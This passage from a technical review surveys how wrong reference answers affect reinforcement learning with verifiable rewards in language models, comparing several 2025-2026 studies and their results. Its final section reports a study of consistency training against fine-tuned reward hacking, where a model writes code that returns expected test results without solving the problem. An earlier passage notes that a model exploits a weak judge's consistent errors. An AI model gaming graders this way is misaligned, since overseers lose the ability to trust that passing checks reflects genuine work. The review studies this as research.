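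*SymNoise*, a later variant that adds or subtracts a fixed amount, reached 69.0% on the same test. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues showed that the test's judge favours longer answers and published a version that corrects for length. NEFTune's original result was not corrected for length, so it probably overstates the improvement.

### When a wrong reference answer matters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, each step works as follows:

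1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

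Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model writes 12 six times and 15 twice. With the correct reference answer, each 12 has an advantage of +0.58 and each 15 has an advantage of −1.73. If the reference is wrongly 15, the signs reverse, and training pushes the model towards 15. But if the reference is wrongly 7,000, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In ordinary classification, by contrast, every wrong label produces a gradient towards the wrong class.

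In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it, meaning that it has a probability above zero, and inactive if it can't. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer appears in the group of sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. If it appears once, its advantage is +2.65, so even a rare match with a wrong reference has a strong effect.

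They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 800 maths problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct reference answers with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model produced during training. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six maths tests and on three tests from other fields. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on the maths tests and 27.7% on the others.

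| Noise rate | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other fields, inactive | Other fields, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.3 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 0.7 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Inactive noise does harm by wasting training problems. Raising it from 10% to 50% lowered maths accuracy by 8.4 points. But only active noise made the model worse than it was before training. Even at 10%, active noise left maths accuracy 6.3 points lower than inactive noise did.

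At a noise rate of 0.5, with half the reference answers wrong, the references were of little use. A method that ignores them and rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer scored 36.9% in maths, slightly more than training on either kind of noisy reference.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit below which correct answers should keep gaining on active wrong ones. The noise rate must be less than

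cA/(cA + B),

where A and B are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. The factor c measures how much learning the correct answer to one problem also helps with another. If A and B are equal, the limit is one half for c = 1 and one third for c = 0.5. The result assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one.

As in image classification, the model improves early in training even on mislabelled problems. Yang and colleagues therefore replace a problem's reference answer with the model's most common answer once that answer has become steadily more frequent and matches the model's usual answer in earlier epochs. At a noise rate of 50%, this correction raised maths accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% with active noise and from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive noise, with almost no extra computation. With 90% active noise, accuracy after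 correction was only 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model's.

Training only on low-loss examples, a standard remedy from classification, cut maths accuracy to 18.1% under 50% active noise. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all answers in the group earned the same reward, so this method selects problems from which the model learns nothing.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models became better at maths even when trained with random rewards or incorrect reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) puts the reported gain from incorrect answers at up to 24% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which was within 5% of the result with correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out reasoning patterns the models had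 already learned.

Zhu and Kang argue that many of the supposedly incorrect references were correct. The references were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automated check had marked wrong. They inspected 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the check marked a correct answer wrong because it was written in a different form from the listed one.

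They used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the supposedly wrong answers with this list, using software and a second language model. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more of them only about 1% of the time, so the cleaning may have missed some. However, a final manual check of 100 cases found no mistakes by the second model.

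They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three epochs. With only wrong reference answers, the model was 9.0% less accurate on MATH-500 than with correct ones. It was also 10.0% less accurate on AIME problems and 8.5% less accurate on AMC problems, both from American mathematics competitions. In a separate analysis of different noise rates, the AIME loss was 11.4%. The 2024 and 2025 AIME tests have 60 problems in total, so a loss of 10 to 11 percentage points would be six or seven problems.

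The loss in average accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5% at a rate of 0.1 to 9.8% at 1.0. Zhu and Kang conclude that no noise rate is safe. The model's average AIME answer also shrank, from 1,343 tokens with correct references to 932 with only wrong ones.

The wrong references were easy to learn because the model had produced them itself. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones. When given several attempts at each test problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, which suggests training narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

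Changing the algorithm didn't solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO at a noise rate of 0.5. One was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true noise rate. All five stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on correct references.

Human errors were harmful too. Zhu and Kang found and corrected mistakes in 372 (62%) of a sample of 600 exercises in writing database queries. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original exercises than on the corrected ones.

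### Experiments that found tolerance

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found little harm at moderate noise rates. They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, typically with 2,048 problems. They replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, a severe form of active noise.

Test accuracy at noise rates up to 0.3 stayed close to the accuracy reached with correct references in most settings. Qwen models still improved on maths and science at a rate of 0.7, but Llama on maths and science, and Qwen on graph puzzles, deteriorated at rates of 0.5 and above. Llama's training reward on maths was almost the same at every noise rate, which suggests it was memorising the references whether they were right or wrong.

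In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added noise to coding tasks by flipping test results instead of changing reference answers. Their training set had 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and a program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they made one random choice for a problem's whole group of programs, reversing all of the group's test results with probability p, and they chose again each time the problem came up.

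Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems after training without noise. The score fell by less than one percentage point at noise rates up to 0.2, by 1.4 points at 0.25 and by 2.0 points at 0.3. It dropped sharply at rates of 0.4 and above. These estimates are uncertain; at a rate of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A short calculation helps to explain this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

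(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At a noise rate of 0.2, 60% of the learning signal remains on average, and at 0.4 only 20% remains. The calculation leaves out the clipping that limits the size of each update and a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers. The noise never changed that penalty, so the model could learn the correct format even at a noise rate of 0.5.

Flipping results separately for each program did more damage than flipping the whole group together. At a noise rate of 0.1, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 0.863 with separate flips and 0.883 with group flips, although only two runs used separate flips. If all eight programs in a group are correct and the whole group flips, the rewards stay equal and the flip has no effect. If only one program's results flip, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is correct.

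A third set of experiments used a model that handles both images and text. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate items on screenshots and to identify 37 breeds of pet. A wrong reference for a screenshot was a randomly placed box that didn't overlap the correct one, and for a pet it was another breed chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

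| Noise rate | Screenshots | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| 0.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.4 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 75.8 | 67.3 |
| 0.8 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.0 | 54.7 |
| Untrained model | 70.6 | 59.2 |

The pet results resemble symmetric label noise in classification. At a noise rate of 0.8, the correct breed is still about nine times as common as any one wrong breed, and accuracy is only 6 points lower than without noise. When every reference is wrong, accuracy falls below that of the untrained model.

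### What explains the difference

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as tolerance. Zhu and Kang treat a loss of 1.5% at a noise rate of 0.1 as evidence that no rate is safe, while Plesner and colleagues regard a loss of about two points at 0.3 as tolerable. Their results are closer than the titles suggest. When Rahman and colleagues say that Qwen keeps its gains at a noise rate of 0.7, they mean that it still improves on the untrained model, though it could still score well below a model trained on correct references.

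The untrained model is also a weak baseline because it may solve a problem but fail to present the answer in the required form. Zhu and Kang therefore included a run that rewarded any answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct. That run did as well as training on only wrong references, or up to 5.6% better, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of wrong references comes from learning the format. The same caution applies to the coding experiment, where Qwen3 8B started at 0.487, partly because many early answers ran out of space before they were complete.

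Correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones probably explain only some of the results in *Spurious Rewards*. Based on the trend Zhu and Kang measured, replacing 16.4% of the wrong references with correct ones would recover about 1.5 points. But the gap between wrong and correct references was at least four points larger in their work, at 9% compared with at most 5% in the original. Other differences in training or testing probably account for the rest.

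How researchers produce the wrong answers also matters. The coding experiment used fresh noise, so no problem kept the same error. Zhu and Kang object that real checking programs repeat the same mistakes. Plesner and colleagues' own results with a language model as the checker support this concern. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at a score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. Still, tolerance doesn't require fresh noise, since Rahman and colleagues' wrong references stayed the same.

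The most surprising result came when Zhu and Kang replaced each reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, which the model would rarely produce. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model, whereas inactive noise would have wasted computation but left the model unchanged. This is probably because the model's answers still occasionally match the reference, and when every reference is random, these accidental matches provide the only learning signal. In a group of 16 answers, a single match has an advantage of +3.87. This experiment doesn't directly test the claim about random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, because a random reward doesn't depend on what the model writes, while a random reference favours one particular number.

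The model's earlier training has a large effect. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text, and Zhu and Kang used it for all their maths experiments, so their results may not hold for other models. To test the effect of earlier training directly, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions. At a noise rate of 0.7, this model improved during RLVR, while the standard instruction-tuned version didn't. Training on the worked solutions alone wasn't enough at this noise rate. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to come largely from their training before RLVR.

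Prior exposure to the test problems is harder to assess. The MATH-500 problems have been public since 2021, and a model that saw them in pre-training might recall the answers whatever the rewards were. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model's last update, but their main results combine these with problems from the previous year. The losses were similar on all three tests. Qwen had probably seen few puzzles like the software-generated graph puzzles that Rahman and colleagues used, and it tolerated less noise on them than in maths. That suggests that familiarity with a subject matters, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorised test answers.

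### Tolerating noise and benefiting from it

None of these experiments shows that adding wrong rewards to correct data improves a model. Some noisy runs scored slightly higher than clean ones. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Plesner and colleagues' best scores were 0.600 without noise, 0.604 at a noise rate of 0.05 and 0.603 at 0.3. The larger gain amounts to less than one question, and each result comes from one run. The researchers say they haven't established any benefit.

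Random label flips helped image networks mainly by preventing memorisation. Additional noise may help less in RLVR, which already involves a lot of randomness because the model writes new answers at every step. Adding randomness to the model's output is a different technique, with mixed results. Xu and colleagues encouraged varied answers early in training and confident ones later. With correct references, this raised accuracy on screenshots from 82.2% to 83.6% but lowered it on pet breeds from 70.7% to 70.0%.

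Noise can also slow training. If only 60% of the signal remains, a model might need about 1.7 times as many steps to make the same progress, and with 40% it might need 2.5 times as many. Each of Plesner and colleagues' runs took about 64 hours on a high-end graphics card, so the extra steps could be expensive. Inactive references waste computation more directly, because the model writes a full group of answers and learns nothing from them.

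### Labels from a weaker model

One experiment outside RLVR did find a benefit from labels that seemed worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied consistency training methods, which train a model on its own answers, often after selecting or revising them. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways, then measured whether consistency training reduced the misbehaviour. One such behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.

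For Llama 3.1 8B, some of the method's own labels were replaced with answers from another model. The table gives the average change in reward hacking across five methods. More negative numbers mean less reward hacking.

| Share of labels replaced | Labels from an 8B model | Labels from a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the smaller model reduced reward hacking more than the method's own labels did, but with labels from the larger model the improvement nearly disappeared. Africa and Mani suggest that the smaller model's answers may add useful variety or may be closer to what the trained model would write.

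These labels are complete answers by another language model, not random flips, so the result provides little evidence about label noise. The smaller model was also weaker only in general ability. Africa and Mani hadn't trained it to exploit graders, so its answers may have been better examples of honest work than the method's own labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because they hadn't trained the 70B model to exploit graders either.

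The numbers should also be treated with caution. The two results in the 0% row should be the same, since neither involves any replacement, but they differ by 5.4 points. A fall of 39 percentage points is impossible because the stated rate of reward hacking before consistency training was 22.78%, so the figures may be relative changes. The main text describes the 8B labeller as an instruction-tuned model, while the appendix calls it a base model. This is a single ablation on one model and one behaviour, and Africa and Mani found that consistency training often increased another behaviour, agreeing with users' mistakes.
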